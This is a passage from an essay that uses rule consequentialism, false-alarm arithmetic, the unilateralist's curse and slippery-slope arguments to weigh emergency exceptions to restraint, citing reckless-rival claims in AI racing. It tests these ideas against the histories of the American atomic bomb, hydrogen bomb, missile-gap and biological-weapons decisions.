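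Critics reply that this rule will make the others pointless. If people may break a promise to avert a disaster, it is hard to see why they may not break one whenever that would do more good. The best code would then gain an exception for every case in which breaking a rule has better results than keeping it. It would require exactly the same acts as act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own results.

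Hooker answers that the disaster rule applies only when a great deal is at stake, so it does not permit breaking rules for slightly better results. He also warns against long lists of exceptions. They are hard to teach, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) explains, each exception tempts people to decide that it covers whatever they already wanted to do. Others know this and trust them less. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ideal Code, Real World*, Hooker asks how much confidence we would have in people who accepted "such highly qualified rules".

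The argument from trust is the stronger of the two, because the argument from size depends on knowing what counts as a disaster. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, discusses a puzzle by Leonard Kahn in which a demon will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John tells a lie. John should obviously lie, but if we remove the victims one at a time, we again face the problem of an arbitrary threshold for disaster.

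Woollard replies, much as threshold deontologists do, that how much harm must be at stake before someone may break a rule depends on the rule. Preventing the torture of one Londoner is enough to justify a lie but might not justify cutting off someone's finger. She also thinks the best code would leave the boundary vague. A sharp line is useful for a motorway speed limit because it helps drivers avoid danger and makes penalties fairer, but hardly anyone meets a torturing demon. Companies and governments that keep facing the same temptation are much more like the drivers, which suggests that a sharp line would be useful for them too.

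A rule consequentialist who answers the reckless-rival argument must allow for reckless rivals. Hooker's formula refers to an "overwhelming majority", which he and others have put at about 90 per cent, so that the code will have rules for dealing with people who reject it. The claimant proposes that one of those rules should be to act before such people do. But suppose two laboratories accept this rule and each sincerely believes the other is the reckless one. Each may then go first, although both would have held back if neither had the permission. A better rule would have to depend on something other than each laboratory's opinion of the other.

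### When false alarms outnumber emergencies

The harm a permission does depends partly on how often actors claim it wrongly. Suppose that restrained actors face 10,000 situations that might be emergencies, and that one in 100 really is. They recognise 90 per cent of the true emergencies and wrongly see an emergency in 10 per cent of the other cases. They will make 90 true claims and 990 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of their claims will be true, even though their judgement is right nine times out of ten.

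Let *G* now stand for the average gain from acting on a true claim, and *L* for the average loss from acting on a false one. The exception does more good than harm if 90*G* is greater than 990*L*, which means that *G* must be more than 11 times *L*. In general, if *b* is the share of situations that are true emergencies, *d* the share of those that the actor detects, and *f* its rate of false alarms, the exception pays only if

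*G*/*L* > (1 − *b*)*f* / (*bd*).

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most.

| What changes | True claims | False claims | Share of claims that are true | *G* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 990 | 8% | 11 × *L* |
| The actor detects every true emergency | 100 | 990 | 9% | 9.9 × *L* |
| False alarms fall from 10% to 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 1.1 × *L* |
| One situation in 10 is an emergency | 900 | 900 | 50% | 1 × *L* |
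| One situation in 1,000 is an emergency | 9 | 999 | 1% | 111 × *L* |

A government that wants to be entitled to an emergency exception should spend its effort on checking for innocent explanations of what a rival is doing. Ruling out more false emergencies would greatly strengthen its claim to the exception, while spotting more real ones would add little because it already finds most of them.

Higher stakes can also make the exception worthwhile. If each override kills 1,000 people and a justified one saves 50,000, the net gain from a true claim is 49,000 lives, or 49 times the loss from a false one. An actor that keeps to the fifty-to-one ratio discussed earlier can therefore be wrong in 11 claims out of 12 and still save more lives than it takes. If only one situation in 1,000 were a true emergency, it would take more lives than it saved, because the gain would have to be 111 times the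 loss to break even.

But actors respond to high stakes by accepting weaker evidence of an emergency. Suppose the actor lowers its standard of evidence until it catches 99 per cent of true emergencies and raises a false alarm in 30 per cent of the other cases. It then makes nine more true claims and 1,980 more false ones, or 220 more false alarms for each extra emergency it catches. Lowering the standard is a good policy only when false alarms do little harm. If the override could itself cause the catastrophe, *L* rises along with *G*, and the policy is a bad one.

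The calculation also leaves out Hooker's point about trust, that an exception can do harm even when nobody uses it. Suppose *G* is 20 times *L*. Over the 10,000 situations, the exception yields a net benefit of 810*L*. But rivals who know about the exception may arm themselves, hide their work or hurry. If this does more harm over the whole period than 810 false alarms would, the exception is not worth having.

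### One mistaken actor is enough

The discussion so far has considered only one actor. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases where several actors can each take the same step alone. In one example, twenty nations could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and the planet cools. No nation in the example has to be selfish or reckless. When any one actor can decide for all, the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the value of acting. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

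If five actors each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly seeing an emergency, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With twenty actors it is 88 per cent. To bring the risk for a group of five down to 10 per cent, each actor would have to cut its own error rate to about 2 per cent.

The same thing happens at auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since no other bidder thought the item was worth the price. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding less. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a sensible actor should likewise ask what the act is probably worth, given that everyone else who could have done it has declined. In their model, the value of an act and the error in each actor's estimate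 of it both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should proceed if its estimate is above zero. With two actors, the threshold for each rises to 0.54, and with four, to 1.

They concede that few people can reason this way under pressure, so they offer simpler remedies. The actors can share their evidence, although this may not end the disagreement and is unsafe when the information itself is dangerous. The actors can also agree on who decides while keeping their own beliefs. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, because only one person's errors would then matter. More realistic choices are to defer to an existing law or institution, or to take a majority vote. If they can't vote, each actor can ask how the others would probably vote and act only if it expects a majority to agree.

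The false-alarm example shows how much this choice matters. The next table uses the same 10,000 situations, with five actors, each as accurate as before.

| Who can decide to act | True emergencies acted on, out of 100 | False alarms acted on, out of 9,900 | *G* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular actor | 90 | 990 | 11 × *L* |
| Any one of the five | 100 | 4,054 | 41 × *L* |
| A majority of the five | 99 | 85 | 0.9 × *L* |
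| All five together | 59 | Fewer than 1 | Almost nothing |

Majority voting catches more emergencies than a single actor would and raises less than a tenth as many false alarms. These results depend on the voters' errors being independent. Five governments that rely on the same faulty intelligence report will all be wrong, and five companies that would profit from acting will tend to err in the same direction.

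The bottom row shows the opposite problem, in which any one actor can block a good act. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld would have released if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. A more practical example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In the table, a rule of unanimity prevents nearly every false alarm but leaves 41 out of 100 true emergencies unaddressed. An agreement that works only if everybody keeps it has the same weakness, since one signatory who underrates it can wreck it for the others. An actor that overrides a joint restraint may therefore be both taking a harmful step and blocking a beneficial arrangement.

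It is also unclear who should vote. The actors able to take a dangerous step are often the ones who wanted to take it, because those who thought it a bad idea never developed the means. A poll of the leading AI companies on whether to go faster would be skewed in this way. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether a nation that means to proceed whatever the result should have a vote, since it would influence the others without accepting the same limit. Excluding such a rival seems fair, but the people the decision puts at risk have the strongest claim to a vote.

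Bostrom and colleagues raise the main historical objection to their own proposal. Mavericks and dissidents began much of what we now regard as progress, often against the wishes of most of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this as a concession that history does not support the proposal. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by saying that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were so hostile to independent action that the curse may have corrected an opposite bias.

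Ellsberg is a poor model for someone who wants to go first in a race. He gave the public information with which to judge its government, and many outsiders might have voted for the leak. A better comparison is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 to hunt and to remind him of home. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and no one could undo his decision.

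### How an exception spreads

The error rates in these examples stay fixed, but using an exception can make further use more likely, partly because of bias in the people who apply it. Hooker (2020) observes in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that bias leads people to underestimate both the size and the probability of the harm their own choices would do to others. He notes elsewhere that most people believe the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country. If such bias doubled the actor's false alarms to 20 per cent, the gain from a true claim would have to be 22 times the loss from a false one. The actor would not notice the change, since each claim would still seem sincere.

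Exceptions can also spread by precedent. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will take a decision you oppose. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, from his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that people often assume an existing rule's justification is probably sound, and then accept other proposals with the same justification. The reason an actor gives for an override therefore matters as much as the override itself. A government that says it broke a treaty because a particular weapon was a week from use sets a narrow precedent, but if it says that someone worse would have acted first, almost anyone in a competition can give the same reason.

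Vague terms let an exception grow without anyone deciding to enlarge it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* points out that legal rules are often unavoidably vague at the margins. A court may extend a rule to a case only slightly beyond the last one. "Imminent" might mean a week in one decision, a month in the next and a year by the fifth. Each extension seems too small to fight over, and anyone who objects looks petty.

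An exception can spread even if nobody changes their mind. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) describes a town considering police cameras on its street lamps. A fifth of voters want no cameras, a fifth want cameras without face recognition or stored recordings, and three-fifths want the full system. In each of the two groups that favour cameras, 30 per cent will vote no because of the expense. A proposal for the full system would therefore fail with 42 per cent, but a proposal for simple cameras passes with 56 per cent. Once the town has paid for the cameras, the objection to the expense disappears, and the full system wins with 60 per cent. The voters who wanted only simple cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least. An override can lower later costs in the same way. A laboratory that builds a forbidden weapon once has the staff, equipment and designs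 for the next one, so a less serious emergency can make building it seem worthwhile.

The most dangerous route is the spiral described earlier, in which a competitor takes one actor's override as evidence of an emergency. Even if the first actor's claim was false, its override makes the competitor's claim true, or much closer to true. When the competitor responds, the first actor will feel vindicated.

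The damage multiplies when one override provokes others. If each override provokes *r* others on average, and *r* is below 1, a single override leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *r*) overrides, counting itself. That total is two when *r* is 0.5 and five when *r* is 0.8. In the original example, two overrides for every false alarm would double *L*, so the gain from a true claim would have to be 22 times the direct loss from a false one. If *r* reaches 1, the chain continues until there is nobody left to provoke.

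### When slippery-slope arguments fail

People can use the same reasoning to oppose any exception, and much of the time they are wrong. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 1985 that a slippery-slope argument rests on a prediction. Its proponent accepts that the decision at hand (the "instant case") may be harmless, but fears that it will make a wrong decision more likely in a future "danger case". Schauer thought that many people exaggerate such claims, and that whoever makes one has to support the prediction. The Incidental Economist gives the example of the US government's power to tax income. In theory the government could set a rate of 100 per cent, which would wreck the economy, but no government has any reason to do that, so the power to tax does not lead to such a rate.

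By this test, the fear that others will copy a reckless-rival exception is fairly well supported. Another actor could cite a rival in order to gain money, power or a military lead, and those are strong incentives. The same test suggests that reducing these incentives would make an exception safer. If an AI company had to forgo any earnings from using its emergency clause, its competitors would have much less reason to imitate it.

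Volokh explains when slippery slopes are unlikely. Suppose 30 per cent of voters want no cameras, 40 per cent want simple ones and 30 per cent want the full system, and voters at each extreme prefer simple cameras to the opposite extreme. The moderates can vote with those who want the full system to install simple cameras, then with those who want none to stop there. The slope arises only if enough people like the middle position least, or change their views after the first step. However, he warns that being able to draw a line does not guarantee safety, because the outcome depends on where other people are likely to draw it.

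*Living on a Slippery Slope* complains that these arguments sway people even when the details are vague or missing. A useful version therefore has to specify the later decision, who would make it, and how the first decision would lead to it. "This will open the floodgates" specifies none of these. The same requirement applies to a claimant who says that restraint will lead step by step to a rival's domination. That claimant is also predicting a slide and must explain each step in the same detail.

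Volokh adds that fear of a slippery slope can also do harm, because people may reject a good measure just to avoid a bad one that might follow. He calls this the slippery slope inefficiency, and his remedy is a firm barrier against the later measure. Gun owners might accept registration if a constitutional right protected them from confiscation. Likewise, people who would never trust an open-ended emergency clause might accept one that ruled out certain acts in all circumstances.

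### The case against strictness

An absolute rule isn't safe either, because it may forbid the one act that would avert a disaster. Nobody thinks that Hooker's driver should leave the car alone and let the power plant explode. Kahn's *Rule consequentialism and disasters* considers the claim that any plausible ethical theory needs a disaster clause or something like it. Even most deontologists accept such a clause, in the form of a threshold.

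In the false-alarm example, an absolute ban prevents 990 mistakes but allows 90 disasters that somebody correctly foresaw. If the disasters are bad enough, the ban does far more harm than good. Suppose that each true emergency would kill eight billion people, and that acting on a false alarm would kill 100 million. The gain from acting on a true claim is then nearly 80 times the loss from acting on a false one, far above the required 11, so the exception is worthwhile even though 11 claims in 12 are false. The fact that most claims are false is not enough to justify the ban, because the calculation already accounts for it.

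The defender's best answer is that acting on a false alarm may be as deadly as the emergency, or may provoke others. This is often true of a race to build or release a dangerous technology, but much less true of other overrides. If an engineer breaks a promise of secrecy to warn the public about a dangerous system and the warning is mistaken, the harm is limited, and other engineers who follow the example will mostly do limited harm too. Banning such exceptions would prevent very little harm and might cause a great deal.

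A stricter rule is not always easier to trust, either. A promise to keep a rule even if doing so kills everyone is hard to believe, and people who expect the promisor to break it in extreme cases will try to guess where the breaking point is. With a written exception, they at least know. Hooker raises a separate problem, arguing that the more sacrifice a rule demands, the harder it is to get people to accept it, until the effort outweighs the rule's benefits.

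An institution that finds a strict rule too hard to follow may drop it altogether, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its unilateral commitments to pause. Suppose that a rule with an emergency clause gives only 90 per cent of the protection of a strict one, because people sometimes misuse the clause, but is never repealed. The strict rule gives full protection while in force, but has a 5 per cent chance of being repealed each year. After three years, the strict rule has only an 86 per cent chance of still being in force, so it offers less protection on average than the rule with the clause, and the gap widens every year. If the chance of repeal were 1 per cent a year, the strict rule would offer more protection on average for a decade. Anyone choosing between the two needs to estimate how long the strict rule would last once it became hard to follow.

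The clause must also be simple enough to apply. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* reports that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity seemed so hard to administer. An emergency clause with a dozen conditions may be at risk for the same reason. If the clause can have only a few conditions, the table of five actors suggests keeping the one that takes the decision away from whoever wants to act.

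## How the claim has fared: weapons built for fear of an enemy's weapons

The false-alarm rates used so far are hypothetical. Real ones are hard to find because an actor who moves to forestall a rival seldom learns what the rival was going to do. Weapons programmes are a partial exception, because governments have opened many of their archives and scientists on both sides have written about their work. Historians can often compare what one country feared with what the other was doing at the time.

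The results varied widely across four American decisions: to build the atomic bomb, to build the hydrogen bomb, to speed up work on long-range missiles, and to give up biological weapons. Only the last created a binding restraint. No treaty or policy forbade the other three weapons, so those cases test the factual premises of the reckless-rival argument but are weak evidence about what happens when an actor breaks its word.

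### The German atomic bomb

In the summer of 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled Nazi Germany, feared that Hitler would get a uranium bomb. He helped draft a warning to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939) has one paragraph on Germany, which reports that the country had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Einstein thought the reason might be that a senior German official's son worked at the Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments. This was thin evidence, but Einstein asked only for someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, money for experiments, and attention to the supply of ore.

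By 1942 the scientists wanted a far larger programme, and they still knew almost nothing about Germany. That June Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States would have any. Compton had no access to intelligence on the German work. He assumed that German physicists were as able as his own and might have started earlier. The warning also supported his request for a larger programme.

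That same month, Hitler decided against a crash programme, as Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the labour and materials. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that when Speer asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what resources he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer thought the scientists were not serious. Holloway has seen an estimate that about 1,000 people worked on the German project in all.

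Belfield and Ruhl nevertheless think the American scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given what they knew. That seems fair. If you have no information about a capable enemy, it is reasonable to assume the enemy is doing what you are doing, and a Nazi monopoly of the bomb would have been a disaster by almost any threshold.

The response to better intelligence is harder to defend. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while definite possibilities remained on the other side. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the Alsos mission captured papers in Strasbourg. The mission was a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies in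 search of German atomic work. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later described the papers as "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons, in a passage reprinted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

Nagel would have required extreme certainty that the danger was real. Groves reversed the usual standard of proof by requiring extreme certainty that there was no danger. Under his rule, an emergency lasts until a country's own troops have searched the enemy's laboratories.

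Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had joined the Manhattan Project only to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He asked to leave once he learned that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb project, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. A US government history, OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, calls him the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons. In *Rotblat Account*, he tries to explain why others stayed. Many wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some thought that leaving would hurt their careers. Most, in his opinion, had no scruples about the work. None of these reasons depended on a German bomb, so the news about Germany would not have changed them.

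The laboratory's intelligence chief also forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, and the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Glover had hoped that acts of moral independence would make it easier for others to refuse, but Rotblat's departure could not do this because his colleagues did not know he had left on moral grounds.

Seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, raised the question again on 11 June 1945, five weeks after Germany surrendered. In *The Franck Report* (1945), named after the committee's chairman, James Franck, they wrote that fear of a German weapon had been the "compelling reason" for working so fast, and that they had worried constantly about German achievements until the last day of the war in Europe. The war there ended almost six months after the discovery at Strasbourg, so either nobody had told them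 about it or they had not been convinced.

Franck and colleagues wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before using it on Japan. They predicted that an arms race would start in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. They were nearly right, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test.

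The Franck Report argued that even if no agreement was possible and a race was inevitable, the United States would do better to delay the start of the race. American production was about to become much easier, while rivals would be working without knowing whether a bomb was possible. A person can therefore be certain that a rival will act and still have a reason to wait.

The American bomb project had no effect on Germany's programme but a large effect on the Soviet one. According to Holloway, Soviet spies obtained a British report in October 1941 showing that a bomb was feasible, and Moscow at first did nothing with it. Stalin approved a small project the following year. As late as May 1945, the project's leaders were asking for only about 400 more people at the main laboratory. After Hiroshima, Stalin made it a crash programme, which by 1951 involved more than 600,000 people, many of them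 mining or prospecting for uranium. Soviet physicists had worked out roughly how much uranium a bomb would need before the Germans invaded in 1941, and Holloway thinks they could have gone ahead without espionage, though more slowly. The American bomb therefore probably brought the Soviet one forward by some years, but was not its only cause.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of 1949 led several American scientists and politicians to call for a "superbomb" that would use a fission explosion to ignite hydrogen fuel. They expected it to be up to a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York, a former director of an American weapons laboratory, wrote that advocates such as Edward Teller thought the Soviet Union was bound to succeed sooner or later. They believed that if the United States held back,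 it would at best be choosing to become a second-class power, and at worst surrendering.

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, about building the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. None of the eight members present supported such an effort, but they did recommend making more fission bombs and adapting them for battlefield use.

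They disagreed about how binding the restraint should be. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the weapon, which they thought might become a weapon of genocide. They doubted that the Russians would have one within a decade, and argued that an American programme would not deter the Russians from trying. If the Russians did build and use one, they thought the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, in the minority, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing", but they proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge, which would have made the American commitment conditional. They thought instruments would very probably detect another country's test, even without inspectors.

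In their annexes, the majority and the minority both answered the reckless-rival argument without assuming that the rival was harmless. The majority denied that going first would keep the Soviet Union from building the hydrogen bomb. The minority added that the United States would find out in time if it had been wrong to wait. On 31 January 1950 President Truman rejected their advice and announced that work on the bomb would continue.

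A good deal of evidence suggests that the Soviet programme was going ahead regardless. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, by Goncharov, a physicist who helped design the Soviet weapons, traces official interest back to 1945. A team began theoretical work in June 1946. In 1948 the government ordered its scientists to study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and by the end of that year the physicist Andrei Sakharov had devised a new design, the Layer Cake. In December 1949, almost two months before Truman's announcement, the head of the Soviet weapons laboratory ordered that more theorists be recruited.

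The Soviet leaders' attitude supports the same conclusion. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* says that they, unlike American leaders, needed no persuading. Sakharov felt an "inner certainty" that the work was indispensable. In his memoirs he wrote that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his circle, who would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a weakness, and exploited it. Holloway reached a similar judgement in *Stalin and the Bomb*. As Amok Dispatch summarises it, he doubted that someone as suspicious as Stalin would have matched American restraint.

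But the timing of the Soviet decisions complicates this picture. Goncharov reports that the 1948 order came within three months after the spy Klaus Fuchs delivered American secrets, and it was only to check whether a bomb was possible. In mid-1949 officials received recommendations to expand the work but held off. Goncharov writes in *The Race Accelerates* that the Soviet atomic committee took up the matter within four days of Truman's announcement, and that the government resolved on 26 February 1950 to develop the weapon.

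The dates show that in January 1950 Moscow had not yet decided to build the hydrogen bomb, as opposed to studying it. They don't prove that Truman caused the later decision, because Soviet officials had also just finished their first atomic bomb, which freed people and money. An American renunciation might have delayed the Soviet decision even if it could not have prevented it. But the advisers' own proposal would have left part of the stimulus in place. They favoured testing fission bombs boosted with a little fusion fuel, so Soviet spies would still have had American fusion research to report.

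The United States exploded a ten-megaton device, too heavy to be a practical weapon, on 1 November 1952. A month later Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet programme, told its scientists to "marshal every effort". On 12 August 1953 they tested the Layer Cake, which fitted in an aircraft but yielded only about 400 kilotons, less than an all-fission bomb the Americans had tested the previous November. A powerful American test in March 1954 convinced Soviet scientists that a better design must exist, and they found it that spring. They tested a megaton-range bomb of that type on 22 November 1955.

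York used these dates to estimate how far waiting would have set the United States back. If it had renounced the weapon and reversed that decision only after the Soviet test of August 1953, he thought it could have had a multi-megaton bomb by 1955 or 1956. Even if the Soviet Union had kept to its actual schedule, the two countries would have reached that point at about the same time. The United States would still have had roughly 3,000 nuclear weapons in 1955, compared with the Soviet Union's 200. York thought the Soviet programme would probably have been slower too, because nobody would have shown its scientists that a better design existed.

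York's estimate is persuasive about the danger of waiting, but less so about how quickly the United States would have caught up. Teller and a colleague, Stanislaw Ulam, found the successful American design in March 1951, after a year of intense work under Truman's order. The Americans might have taken longer to find it if they had started later. York also knew how large each side's arsenal had become, whereas Truman's advisers feared that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. Even allowing for these doubts, Truman could have waited for evidence at an acceptable risk, but that does not mean Stalin would have waited too.

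### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. American intelligence analysts estimated in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that a "missile gap" was opening. Experts feared that the Soviet Union could blackmail the world or destroy American forces in a surprise attack.

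The missile gap actually favored the United States. Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, then an adviser on nuclear planning, who recalled that in 1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBMs and the United States about forty. He attributed the Soviet figure to that year's intelligence estimate. The declassified estimate gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, but even the top of that range is a small fraction of what Americans had feared.

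The forecasters made the understandable mistake of estimating how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, and policymakers took that as the number they would produce. The Soviet Union had decided to build only a few of its first, cumbersome model and wait for a better one. The American army and navy doubted the alarming figures, but Belfield and Ruhl report that officials sidelined their dissent and kept the true numbers secret for years. The air force had the most to gain from a large estimate because it would operate most of the new American missiles.

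Belfield and Ruhl blame the scare for hastening the arrival of ICBMs, which left presidents only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. They are partly right. The United States had already made an ICBM a top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, so the scare did more to speed up and enlarge the programme than to start it. Correcting the estimates of Soviet missiles in 1961 did little to shrink it. By 1967 the country had more than 1,000 ICBMs. The Soviet Union, which now faced a real gap, overtook the United States around the end of the decade. The two governments did not agree to freeze their numbers of launchers until 1972.

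American forecasts sometimes underestimated Soviet weapons too. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in the 1970s that the United States had not been the leading cause of the arms race, as Trachtenberg (2020) recounts in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*. Wohlstetter compared American forecasts with later Soviet deployments and found that the forecasts had been too low for much of the 1960s. Analysts embarrassed by the false alarm over the missile gap may have become slow to recognise a real build-up, and a judge who remembers only that false alarm could make the same mistake.

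### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, after the United States had spent more than 25 years developing them. He did not make this conditional on what any other country did. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and kept only defensive research. In 1972 the Soviet Union joined the United States and Britain in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of such weapons but has no system of inspections.

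The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, as part of a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme only in 1992.

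In this case, the rival was as reckless as anyone could have feared. It broke a treaty, handled lethal germs carelessly and lied about the results. The case shows that claims about rivals are not always exaggerated. It also counts against the hope that one country's good example will be enough to restrain another.

Yet Nixon's decision still has many defenders, because the remaining premises of the reckless-rival argument fail. An American arsenal would not have prevented a Soviet one, since the Soviet Union had pursued these weapons while the American programme was running. The United States also did not need germs to deter a germ attack, because it could threaten nuclear retaliation. And a country with a large nuclear arsenal had little to gain by developing a cheap weapon of mass killing that poorer states might copy. The convention allowed it to develop vaccines and detectors, which would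 have been more useful in an attack than anthrax bombs.

A critic can reply that people who build weapons learn what to look for in an enemy's programme, and that restraint without inspections made deception easier. Both points have some force, but they support better intelligence, a stronger treaty and perhaps more defensive research, all of which a country can pursue without breaking its promise.

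The Soviets had their own version of the argument. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote after defecting in 1992 that he had long believed the Americans had a secret programme too. He changed his mind only after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991. A country may therefore observe a restraint and still fail to reassure a suspicious rival that cannot check it.

This case also differs from the hydrogen bomb in how hard violations were to detect. Fermi and Rabi were willing to rely on a pledge without inspections because they thought a hydrogen bomb test would be hard to hide. Western governments suspected the truth about Sverdlovsk within a year or so, but lacked proof for more than a decade. The United States could not have counted on discovering a secret Soviet lead in biological weapons in time to respond, so its restraint was safe mainly because that lead was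 not decisive.

### What four cases can support

| Weapon | American fear | What the rival was doing | What followed | Did restraint return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | A German bomb, perhaps in 1943 | Small-scale research, with no crash programme | The United States built the bomb; after Hiroshima the Soviet Union rushed to catch up | No |
| Hydrogen bomb | A Soviet bomb, perhaps first | Research since 1946, but no decision to build by January 1950 | The Soviet Union resolved to build it within a month of Truman's announcement | No |
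| ICBMs | Up to 100 Soviet missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1962 | About four missiles in 1961 | Both sides eventually built more than 1,000 | Partly, by agreement in 1972 |
| Biological weapons | A secret Soviet programme | A large secret programme | The United States held back and the Soviet Union did not | The American restraint never lapsed |

Two of the four fears, those of the German bomb and the missile gap, turned out to be false. Four cases are too few to show that about half of all such claims are false. If every claim had the same independent 20 per cent chance of being false, exactly two of four would be false about 15 per cent of the time, and the figure would be the same if the chance were 80 per cent. We therefore cannot tell from this record whether most such alarms are sound.

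The cases are not independent either, since three of them involve the same two governments and each decision shaped the next. They are also not a random sample. Belfield and Ruhl chose the German bomb and the missile gap because they illustrate mistaken races, and they say that some sprints for new weapons are justified. Someone who wanted to show that such fears can be correct might begin with Iraq, where inspectors found after the 1991 war that the nuclear programme was much further advanced than Western intelligence had believed. But they would also have to include Iraq in 2003, when the United States and Britain invaded partly over weapons programmes that no longer existed.

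Some evidence is missing altogether. Nobody can observe an attack that an arsenal deterred, and if a government decides against a weapon and no rival builds it, historians may never hear of the decision. It also matters whose point of view is considered. In August 1945 Soviet leaders feared a rival that already had the atomic bomb and had just used it twice, so their fear was better founded than that of any American in the table. People still dispute whether the Soviet response made the world safer. Goncharov believes that nuclear weapons have made war between the major powers impossible. Sakharov noted that there had been no third world war in more than forty years, but told readers he was "not at all sure" that the bombs deserved the credit.

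Even the idea that each side's build-up provokes the other can be challenged. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, recommends three Cold War studies of this action-reaction model, all prompted by concern that it had led to bad American policy. The rush to build atomic weapons after Hiroshima supports the model, but the biological weapons case counts against it, because American restraint did not produce Soviet restraint. The general pattern is too weak to predict how a particular rival will react, so a forecast has to draw on what is known about that rival's aims and resources.

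In all three cases where the United States built the weapon, the programme outlasted the fear that had justified or accelerated it, or grew beyond what that fear required. This more limited finding does not depend on how often alarms are false. A programme acquires staff, budgets and new purposes, and the people who could report that the danger has passed are often bound to secrecy or have reasons to continue. A claimant who promises to stop once the danger is over is therefore promising to do what none of these three programmes did.

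The cases also suggest asking how soon a mistake in holding back would come to light, and whether there would still be time to recover. The answers were fairly reassuring for the hydrogen bomb, but may be less so for artificial intelligence. Belfield and Ruhl warn that software is harder to verify than traditional military technology, and cite the researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could easily fake advances in AI and frighten others into trying to match them. Anyone can test a publicly released model, so the warning applies mainly to systems that a rival keeps secret. For those, claimants and sceptics alike may be unable to show whether the rival is close.

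## How law writes emergency exceptions and holds people to them

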